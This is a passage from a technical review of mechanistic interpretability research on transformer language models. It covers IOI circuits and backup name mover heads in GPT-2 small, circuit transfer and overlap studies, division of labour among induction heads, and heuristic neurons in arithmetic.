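According to the three-step account of IOI, the model discards any name that occurs more than once, so it should fail when the indirect object is repeated too. Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-2 small on such sentences, but not their circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on two types of these sentences, with 200 prompts of each. DoubleIO sentences mention the indirect object twice. In the example about John and Mary, "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink. TripleIO sentences add a third mention, "Mary sat on a bench", so that the right answer occurs more often than the wrong one.

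| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions make the full model perform worse, as the three-step account would predict, though it still favours the right name. The circuit's performance barely drops. Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the way researchers run a circuit in isolation, rather than to the circuit having a better method for the task.

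In the original circuit, information about repetition reaches the final "to" only from the second "John". Mean ablation blocks the paths from every other word, because they had little effect on ordinary IOI sentences. In a DoubleIO sentence, the second "Mary" is also a repetition. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John" because the ablation has blocked the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The name movers then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It doesn't occur on ordinary IOI sentences, where only one name is repeated.

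New circuits found on the two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, contained every head of the original circuit. Their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the differences were added connections from the extra names. This appears to be strong evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all three kinds of sentence.

But a list of heads doesn't show how much each head contributes or which words it responds to, and both can change between variants even when the list stays the same. In the full model, several heads, especially the name movers, divided their attention differently on the new sentences. The circuit's scores of 1.29 and 2.59 would also pass a test that checks only whether the circuit falls short of the model, even though its behaviour is further from the model's than it was on ordinary IOI.

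### Letting the model group the inputs

Comparing variants requires someone to think of the right ones, so Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically. For each prompt, they marked the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution score. They compressed the resulting pattern to 20 numbers, grouped similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and found a separate circuit for each group. The clustering did not use information about which task or variant a prompt came from.

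On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Within IOI, it separated names from letters perfectly and put all 99 three-person sentences in a group of their own. It mostly separated ordinary two-person sentences from those with a filler sentence. When the mixture contained ABBA, BABA and passive sentences, most ABBA sentences fell into one group and most BABA sentences into another, while the passive sentences were spread over all three groups. In Llama and Qwen, ABBA and BABA sentences shared a group. This fits the transfer scores, where name order mattered more in GPT-2 small than in the larger models.

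For the mixtures within a task, though, Rai and colleagues gave the method the number of groups, setting it to the number of variants. Their automatic rule for choosing this number had typically picked ten when there were only two or three variants.

They also tested whether each group's circuit worked on the other group's inputs, and compared the results with circuits from random groups of the same size. Of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, four showed a clear division between the groups' circuits and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random groups showed a division in two pairs. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering seems able to detect large differences between inputs, but it would be unreliable for finding the inputs where a single head matters.

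Franco and colleagues reach the name-order result with a different method. It starts from heads that directly affect the answer and identifies what makes each one attend where it does. To do this, it splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and each output into directions that the head's attention responds to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it finds an average of 85 components and 154 connections per sentence.

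These circuits form clusters that correspond to name order in GPT-2 small and to smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the components were again largely the same, but many signals were specific to one language.

A head may do the same job on two kinds of input while relying on different information for each. It would not be a specialist in the usual sense, because it is needed on both. But the components that supply its information could be specialists, and comparing only which heads belong to the circuit would not reveal any difference.

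### Different connections, same mechanism

Many differences between circuits mean little. When Rai and colleagues split a single variant into halves and found a circuit on each, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. Pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred in one direction had 0.55. Only the seven pairs with no transfer were noticeably lower, at 0.45. Two random sets of connections would overlap by about 0.03, so all of these circuits have a lot in common, but we can't tell from an overlap of 0.55 whether two variants share a mechanism.

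The choice of attribution method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two attribution methods on six tasks and five models, with circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG alone found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

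They also removed the circuits to test how specific each was to its task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Many of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which the model needs for almost everything. By contrast, removing circuits made of individual MLP neurons hurt their own task much more than others. But the neurons varied so much between examples that the shared set typically covered only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

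This need not conflict with the finding that the addition circuit fails completely on entity binding, because the two experiments measure different things. Li and Subramani removed whole components and left the rest of the model running, whereas Rai and colleagues kept selected connections and disabled everything else. Two tasks can both depend on an MLP block while needing different connections to and from it.

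In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to reading differences between circuits as specialization. In their main task, copying, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words are in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, they found a circuit three times on each of four frequency bands and a control set, which gave 75 circuits.

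The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rarer words were larger. Circuits also differed between repeated searches on the same band. The connections that seemed specific to one band improved performance on the other bands as well. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent specialization by frequency "phantom specialization".

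Redundancy could plausibly explain why the circuits differ. When either of two connections is enough on its own, a greedy search may keep one connection for one set of words and the other for a different set, even though the model uses both connections in the same way on both sets.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Ablations confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected this difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same result as copying. The tests did not cover specialization at particular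 word positions or within a component.

They also object that Franco and colleagues never tested whether a circuit for one kind of IOI sentence works on the others. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues, who found that circuits for single prompts depend strongly on the template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits and that no single circuit may cover a whole task. The copying experiment shows that overlap alone can't establish this.

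The transfer scores from Rai and colleagues partly fill the gap for name order in GPT-2 small, and they show a difference in one direction. There is also a reason to expect name order to matter more than word frequency. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, while changing the order of the names changes the positions that the S-inhibition heads have to signal. The two studies agree on copying itself, since circuits transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons between sequence-completion variants.

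Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show how different two circuits for the same inputs can be. They found a small circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, which is 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Both circuits rank the right name above the wrong one in every sentence. In a further search, they found a circuit with just three connections, and good circuits still existed when any one of the three was excluded.

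This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a circuit as the only mechanism behind a task. The evidence for redundancy in normal operation is weaker. Chen and colleagues distinguish their finding from backup heads and argue that the alternative circuits coexist in the intact model. But they tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero, a state the model is never in when it processes text. They also counted an answer as correct whenever the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one, so a circuit could pass with a logit difference far below the model's usual 3.5.

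Another of their results suggests that the second circuit is not a spare for the first, even though it can do the task when it runs alone. When they removed the first circuit's connections and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. This left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place. The second circuit may have failed to take over because the 96 missing connections are crucial, or because the rest of the model interferes.

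## Whether the backup heads for IOI serve different inputs

We can learn little about any one head by comparing whole circuits, so we have to examine the eight backup name movers individually to find out whether they have other functions. They could process text unrelated to IOI, or contribute on some IOI sentences but not others. The evidence that they process other text is patchy and mostly concerns head 10.2. There is almost no evidence for or against the possibility that they contribute only on certain IOI sentences.

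### What each head does in the intact model

Although the eight heads share a label, Wang and colleagues found four kinds of behaviour among them. They looked at where each head attends at the final "to" and which name it then supports, with the primary heads still in place. In the example about Mary and John, their appendix describes the heads as follows:

| Heads | Attend to | Effect on the names |
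|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly "Mary" | Raise "Mary", much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" about equally | Raise both |
| 11.2 | The first "John" more than "Mary" | Raises mainly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Negative |

They show plots for four of the eight heads and say that they did not investigate the differences thoroughly.

The main text gives a different account of 9.7. It describes a head that seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy them, which would raise the score of "John", and by elimination this head must be 9.7. But according to the appendix, 9.7's output is negative, which would lower the score of "John" and so help the right answer. The appendix fits the other results better. When the primary heads had already been removed from the circuit, removing 9.7 as well lowered the logit difference, whereas removing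 a head that copied "John" should have raised it. 9.7 could not have changed its behaviour in response to the ablation, because none of the primary heads comes before it.

Head 9.7 may also do something unrelated to the choice between the two names. The evidence comes from swap graphs, a method for finding what information a component passes on. For each pair of sentences, the experimenter runs the model on one sentence but gives a single head the input it would receive on the other. If the model's output hardly changes, the head probably passes on the same information for both sentences. The experimenter then groups the interchangeable sentences and looks for what those in each group have in common.

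For the primary head 9.9, the groups correspond to the name of the indirect object, as expected. For 9.7, they correspond to the gender of the subject. It isn't clear how the model uses the subject's gender, though one speculation is that it may help predict a word like "his" after "John gave a drink to". Swap graphs can pick up an effect of this kind because they usually compare the full set of next-word probabilities, whereas the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would miss it. The result is exploratory, and such graphs typically cover only about a hundred sentences.

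Head 11.2 is also an unusual spare because it favours "John". This fits the earlier noising result that the head hurts IOI in the intact model and helps only after ablation of the primary heads. Training might keep a head that hurts IOI if the head helps on other text, as head 10.7 does through copy suppression. But no experiment has shown which text 11.2 would help on.

### Copying on other text

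Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, the model can predict each token by looking back at the first half. They measured how strongly each head's output pointed towards the correct next token. Most of the name movers, backups and negative name movers had a noticeable effect, which was negative for the negative name movers.

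These sequences contain no givers or receivers, and the experimenters had ablated nothing. Most of the backups therefore contribute to copying even when the name movers are intact, at least on this artificial text. However, the test measured direct contributions, not the effect of removing a head. Several heads supported the same token, so the model might have predicted it just as well if any one backup were removed.

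The most relevant observation available is Rushing and Nanda's, that backup heads also move names on more general text. It shows that some backup heads sometimes move names outside IOI, but not whether the prediction depends on it. Rushing and Nanda don't report the number of prompts, how often this happens or a breakdown by head, and they credit two colleagues with preliminary results used in this part of their paper.

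A related experiment replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read. The backup heads then began to move names. Again, there are no figures for the size of the effect or the number of prompts.

As Rushing and Nanda point out, this swap is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP in between. For 11.2 and 11.9, using the stream from the start of layer 9 removes the effect of two layers, including all three primary heads, the negative head 10.7 and six other backups. If these two heads can still move names, the information they need must already be available before layer 9. But the experiment can't show which of the missing components normally suppresses them. It also can't show anything new about 9.0 and 9.7, which read the same stream as 9.6 and 9.9 in the intact model.

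### Head 10.2 and heads with several roles

The evidence for one of the eight backup heads is much more specific. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every attention head in GPT-2 small and found that most seem to have more than one role.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and they often correspond to something recognizable, such as "the current sentence is a question". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer, on the outputs of its twelve heads placed end to end:

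z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here z is the combined output, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Because the heads are placed end to end, each direction consists of twelve slices, one per head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

where ‖dᵢₖ‖ is the length of the head's slice. If that slice has length 0.8 and the other eleven lengths add up to 1.2, the head's share is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4.

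For each of the 144 heads, one researcher inspected the ten features with the highest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The other 130 (90%) seemed to perform at least two different tasks.

This figure depends heavily on human judgement. A head with nine related features and one unrelated feature would count as having several roles, but the unrelated feature might be an artefact of the autoencoder. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some heads with a single role, so their summary's "at least 90%" is a little too confident. The share of features they could interpret also varied across the layers that contain the backups. In samples of 30 features per layer, it was 77% in layer 9, 80% in layer 10 and 63% in layer 11.

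The 90% figure isn't specific to the backups either. At that rate, we would expect about seven of any eight heads in the model to have several roles. The backups therefore probably have other roles too, but the figure doesn't show what those roles are.

For head 10.2, Kissane and colleagues went further. Its features suggested two unrelated tasks:

- **Copying digits**, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", where the model has to repeat the 8.
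- **Completing URLs**, where the model has to continue an address such as "pic.twitter.com/" with a plausible string of characters.

They built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. On both tasks, removing 10.2 changed the model's prediction error more than removing any other head in that layer, including the primary name mover 10.0 and three other backups (10.1, 10.6 and 10.10). The comparison did not cover other layers, which may contain heads that matter more than 10.2 for either task.

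Removing head 10.2 matters on some inputs other than IOI even when everything else is intact, which is good evidence that it is a specialist on those inputs. On IOI it appears to act as a backup, since its effect grows after the primary heads are ablated.

The connection between these roles is only an inference. Perhaps training shaped head 10.2 to repeat earlier tokens such as digits, and the same weights let it copy a name when the name movers no longer do so. Kissane and colleagues did not test this, and URL completion doesn't obviously involve copying. The head could have several separate functions, one of which happens to be useful for IOI.

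### Fine-tuning and head 10.10

Head 10.10 already resembles a name mover, and a little extra training makes it a strong one. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on 6,360 IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, the average logit difference had risen from 3.56 to 11.56, and the direct contribution of 10.10 from 0.4 to 1.8.

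Chhabra and colleagues describe this as a change of mechanism from backup to name mover, which seems too strong because the head was already attending to the right name and copying it. Its contribution grew 4.5 times while the total logit difference grew 3.2 times, so a general strengthening of the circuit could account for much of the change.

The starting contribution of 0.4 logits is more informative here. It is about 11% of the original logit difference, which is a lot for a supposedly dormant spare. But fine-tuning on IOI shows at most how easily 10.10 can take on a larger share of the same task, not whether it does anything useful on other text.

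In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences that ended in a random name instead of the indirect object. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and the backups were impaired too. The researchers traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which had begun to direct attention away from both names. The backups therefore seem to rely on the same signal from the S-inhibition heads as the name movers do, at least in the retrained model.

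They also found that self-repair after ablating head 9.9 increased with fine-tuning, roughly linearly at first. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backups may explain this. A simpler possible explanation is that the direct contribution of 9.9 was also growing. If later components always restored 60% of that contribution, self-repair would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 logits as the contribution rose from 1 to 3, without any new backups.

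### Heads that look idle on another task

In a larger model, some heads look useless on one task but are essential on another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Because GPT-2 small does this task poorly, they used GPT-2 Medium, so the head numbers below refer to different heads from those above.

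Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Most of the heads that copy names in IOI also copy colours, so "name mover" describes only what they do in IOI. Their relative contributions differed between the tasks, with 18.5 contributing much more to IOI and 15.14 contributing most to Colored Objects.

The heads that the circuits don't share are more relevant to redundancy. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name. In Colored Objects, the same heads attended to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones, and replacing their output improved performance by about 1–3% of the logit difference. Head 19.1, a negative mover, was the most important head for the final prediction in IOI. In Colored Objects, it had little effect and mostly attended to the first token, which often indicates that a head is inactive. Someone who had tested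 only Colored Objects might have called these heads redundant.

The inhibition heads can still suppress wrong answers in the colour task if something directs their attention to those answers. The unmodified model always named one of the three colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in IOI. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%.

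This intervention shows that the heads had kept their function even though the task didn't normally use it. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself, because the intervention used knowledge of the right answer. The experiments did not examine the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, so they provide only an analogy for those heads. The analogy is close for head 11.2, which hurts IOI performance in the intact model and could be useful on other inputs.

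### Dropout, iterative inference and specialization

There are three main explanations for why the backup heads exist, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout during training selected spares | Weaker backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout | Self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which had no dropout; no such comparison for GPT-2 small |
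| Iterative inference: any capable head does a job that is still undone | Later heads do less when earlier ones have done the job, on IOI and on other text | Fits several heads in layers 10 and 11, but not 9.0 or 9.7 |
| The heads specialize in other inputs | Removing one backup alone does damage on some other text | Found for 10.2; untested for the other seven |

Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout explains the backup heads, but did not test this. If training dropped each attention weight with a probability of 10%, independently for every head, all three primary heads would lose their attention to "Mary" at once in only 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases, but at least one would lose it in 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Dropout would therefore mostly reward heads for covering the loss of one name mover, rather than the loss of all three that the usual ablation causes. This is consistent with the co-ablation result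 that removing a single primary head reveals most of the known backups, but iterative inference would also predict that result.

Evidence that a backup head also serves other inputs wouldn't rule out dropout as the cause of its backup behavior either. Training could strengthen a head's response to missing name movers even if the head also handles digits. The most direct test would be to train GPT-2 small with and without dropout and repeat the IOI ablations on both versions.

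On the iterative inference account, a backup head copies the name only if no earlier head has left a signal that the name has already been copied. This explains why backups attend less to "Mary" when the name movers are copying it, and why they begin copying names when they receive the name movers' input.

Rushing and Nanda add that the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups. Only two backups, 11.2 and 11.9, are in later layers than all three name movers. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so they can't respond to those heads, and the other four backups are in the same layer as name mover 10.0.

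Head 10.0 is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a signal that the name has already been moved is enough to stop any head that can move it. Head 10.0 reads the same residual stream as the four backups in its layer, after 9.6 and 9.9 have moved the name, yet it moves the name again. The heads must differ in how strongly they respond to the signal, or in what else makes them attend to a name. A graded version of the hypothesis allows for this, and it also fits better with the finding that many later heads respond in proportion to the missing signal instead of switching on.

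Rushing and Nanda found a graded response in heads other than the IOI backup heads. They added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to the head's own input at one, three and five times its normal strength, and the head's direct effect shrank more with each increase. Other heads became stronger instead, so this response is not a general property of attention heads.

The ablations of 10.2 match what specialization predicts well. For the other heads, we have only hints, such as the gender groups for 9.7 and the way 11.2 hurts IOI. Specialization and iterative inference both predict that a backup will move names on ordinary text, so telling them apart depends on when it does this. Iterative inference is enough to explain a backup that moves names only where earlier heads have failed to, but a backup that moves them on a recognizable kind of text, whether or not the earlier heads are active,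 is a specialist.

All three explanations can be true of the same head, because dropout concerns how a head developed and iterative inference concerns how it responds during a prediction. The graded form of iterative inference currently has the best support for the later backups on IOI. It can't explain all eight backup heads, which is unsurprising because they were selected for a shared effect, not a shared behaviour.

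### Different cases within IOI

Even if every backup had a function on other text, some might also handle particular IOI sentences. A direct test would measure each backup's effect separately for the two name orders and for different name positions and distances between the names. None of the studies described here reports such a test, although one may exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used both name orders but averaged the backups' results across them.

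Heads 10.2 and 11.9 are described as attending about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". They may divide their attention in every sentence, but equal averages could also come from a head that attends to only one of the names in each sentence. Suppose a head always gives 40% of its attention to whichever name comes first and none to the other. It attends to "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store" and to "John" in "When John and Mary went to the store". Over an equal mixture of the two orders, each name receives 20% on average.

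Such a head would help with one name order and hurt with the other. If it raised the logit difference by 0.3 on ABBA sentences and lowered it by 0.3 on BABA sentences, its average effect would be zero. Head 10.2's small effect in the intact model (+0.05 logits) would fit this pattern, but it would also fit a head that always copies both names equally. Measuring the effect separately for each name order would distinguish the two.

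Two other findings support starting with name order. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ABBA sentences works less well on BABA sentences, though that comparison did not show which backup heads, if any, were responsible. Kissane and colleagues also found features in layer 5 that indicate whether the repeated name first occurs before or after the word "and", which is the difference between the two orders.

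To check this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version, they changed all the names and added text at the beginning and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation of the same outputs. In another version, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

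This makes distance a less promising way to divide the cases than name order, at least for the signal that reaches the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues likewise found that replacing the output of earlier heads with output from sentences with longer openings barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57. A backup head's own attention could still depend on distance, since both experiments replaced the output of earlier heads and measured only the final answer.

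## Division of labour among similar components in other tasks

We still lack a test that sorts inputs into groups and compares the backup name movers on each group. Kissane and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two induction heads in GPT-2 small. The heads seemed redundant until the researchers varied the length of the repeated text.

### How induction heads continue repeated text

On ordinary text, induction heads continue repeated passages. If a text mentions "Dana Whitlock" and the model later reads "Dana" again, an induction head finds "Whitlock", the word that followed "Dana" the first time, and copies it to the output.

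A single head can perform induction for many words. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 autoencoder features that came mainly from one induction head. Of these, 450 passed a test for induction behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 features from elsewhere in the layer. If one head can cover hundreds of words, it isn't obvious why GPT-2 small needs several induction heads, including 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10.

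### Long and short repeats

Induction can match one token or several, and the matching tokens are called the prefix. If a text contains A B C and the model later reads B, the prefix is one token long. If the model later reads A B, the prefix is two tokens long, which is better evidence that C comes next, especially when B is a common word such as "the".

Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each of the two heads. The features of 5.1 tended to activate when the prefix was at least two tokens long, which suggested that 5.1 specializes in long repeats. They then ran four tests that did not use the autoencoder.

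Two of the tests measured the induction score, which is the average attention a head gives to the token that induction predicts. One used random tokens with repeats of different lengths. The other used real passages from the training data that contained long repeats, and shortened each match to a single token by replacing the second A in "A B C … A B" with a random token.

| Input | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
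|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, one-token prefix | Below 0.3 | About 0.7 |
| Random tokens, longer prefix | Above 0.7 | Somewhat higher than for one token |
| Real text, long prefix | 0.55 | Not stated |
| The same text, prefix cut to one token | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The third test measured direct effects, because a head can attend to a token without doing much for the prediction. Head 5.1's direct effect on the correct next token rose sharply once the prefix was longer than one token, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. For the fourth test, the researchers randomly sampled training text and kept the cases where a head gave a token an attention weight of at least 0.3 (other thresholds gave similar results). In these cases, head 5.1 was mostly continuing long repeats, while head 5.5 was mostly continuing one-token repeats.

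In real text, 5.1 almost stops attending to the predicted token when only one token matches. Head 5.5 attends to it after both short and long prefixes, with about the same direct effect, so it is better described as a generalist than as a second specialist alongside 5.1. Kissane and colleagues' list of notable heads also labels 5.5 simply as an induction head. The fourth test may make 5.5 look more specialized than it is, because one-token repeats are probably much more common in ordinary text than longer ones. A head that responded equally to both kinds would still be active mostly on short ones.

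The heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit fit this description. In the sentence about Mary and John, "John" follows "and" the first time and a comma the second, so only the name itself recurs. A head that needs two matching tokens should contribute little here, and Wang and colleagues' circuit includes head 5.5 but not 5.1.

None of the four tests removed either head, so we don't know how much the model depends on 5.1. Both heads attend to the same token after a long prefix, and 5.5 might be enough on its own. If so, 5.1 would be active only on particular inputs but still redundant on them. Ablating each head and measuring the loss separately for short and long repeats would settle this.

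The split also does not always occur. Kissane and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on a two-layer model, in which both induction heads studied continued long repeats.

### Induction heads that duplicate each other

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found much less division of labour in a small transformer they trained, which had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input had the form "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for images of handwritten characters and digits for their labels. The model had to give the label that followed the earlier A. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to look back for them instead of memorizing them.

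After training, the model was right 99.99% of the time, and all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. The researchers then turned off either one head at a time, as in a standard ablation, or all but one.

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except head 3, the strongest | About 98% |
| Only head 3 | About 98% |
| Only head 2 | 75% |

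Removing any one head other than head 3 made almost no difference. A researcher who relied on single ablations would have concluded that the other seven heads did nothing, although together they can nearly solve the task.

We can apply the interaction formula by treating head 3 as one component and the other seven heads as another. Removing either lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Without any second-layer heads, the model could at best guess between the two labels in the sequence, so removing both should lower accuracy by at least 50 points. The interaction is then at least 50 − 2 − 2 = +46 points, which indicates strong redundancy.

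This redundancy can't come from backup behaviour, because the eight heads are in the same layer and removing head 3 doesn't change the outputs of the others. The other heads must already have been making their contributions in the intact model, so they are duplicates.

Singh and colleagues call the heads additive. When they switched the heads on one by one, starting with the strongest, the model's prediction error fell with each addition. The same happened when they left head 3 off throughout. This shows that every head helps, although most of the heads' contributions don't show up in accuracy. The steady fall doesn't prove that the contributions add up exactly.

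The researchers also trained versions of the model with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on from the start. Whichever head they used, the model learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. With head 3 and any one other head, training was nearly as fast as with all eight. The extra heads therefore seem to help the model learn sooner, even though it can do without them afterwards. Training can produce heads that later look spare, and it did so here without dropout.

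The division of labour was clearer in the first layer. Singh and colleagues removed the output of some first-layer heads while holding fixed either where the second-layer heads attended or the content they could copy.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention held fixed | Accuracy with content held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

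Heads 1, 2 and 5 mainly determine where the induction heads attend, and the other five mainly affect what they copy. Both groups work on every input, and the model needs both. The three previous token heads in the first group are redundant, though, since any one of them can support at least one of the strong induction heads.

Singh and colleagues also asked whether the weaker induction heads correct the mistakes of head 3, which would be a form of specialization. They found mixed evidence. On the 1,553 training sequences (out of 78,400) that head 3 got wrong by itself, the other heads generally did worse than usual, so these sequences are probably just harder.

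The heads showed some sign of specialization in copying. The researchers forced each head to attend to the correct label, so that any remaining mistakes came from the copying step. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, while heads 1 and 5 almost never made mistakes on those two. But head 3 made only 58 mistakes in total under these conditions, less than 0.1% of the sequences. Specialization this slight can't explain why the model has eight induction heads.

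This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-2 small, because every sequence in Singh and colleagues' experiment had the same length and required a match on a single image. The heads therefore had no long and short repeats to divide between them. The experiment shows that a model can have many induction heads without needing them for different inputs, but not that the induction heads in a model trained on ordinary text are all duplicates.

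### Rules for different numbers in arithmetic

In arithmetic, the labour is divided much more finely, between individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examines how Llama-3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model write the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, are enough for each of the four operations. Around 45% of the neurons important for one operation are not important for any of the others.

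Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active on subtraction prompts when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. It can't identify 158, the correct answer to the example, on its own. But if another neuron raises the logits of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and further rules can narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

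They matched neurons to rules by comparing the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that fit a rule. If the overlap was above 0.6, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed a rule. But they chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons' activity, so the categories may not be the ones the model uses.

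To test whether the neurons matter on the prompts that fit their rules, they zeroed all the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy usually fell further on the prompts that fit, as we would expect if the neurons were specialists. But the average fall on those prompts was only 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%.

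Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still got most of these prompts right. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their rule, and each prompt fits several rules, so other neurons still support the answer. In a second test, they took a single prompt and removed neurons for several of the rules it fits. This caused far more errors than removing the same number of neurons for rules it doesn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

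Each neuron therefore contributes to only some sums, but the answer to any one sum depends on several neurons. These neurons can compensate for each other's loss without being backups, since they all contributed to the answer before the ablation.

The same mechanism can also produce errors. In a comparison of 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The errors therefore did not come from a shortage of applicable rules, and the number of matching neurons is a poor guide to whether they support the right answer enough.

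Similar results in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-70B suggest that this isn't limited to one model or to small models. All of these models represent multi-digit numbers as single tokens, and a model that tokenizes each digit separately might work differently.

Rai and colleagues found no pair of addition variants in Llama-3.1-8B whose circuits failed to transfer in both directions. This does not necessarily conflict with the results above, because their circuits treat each MLP layer as one unit. Two sums can use different neurons in the same layer, and a circuit of whole layers would not show the difference.

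### Several sources for one fact

When a model recalls a fact, components with different functions contribute to the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied this in Pythia-2.8B in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "The Colosseum" is the subject and "is in the country of" is the relation.

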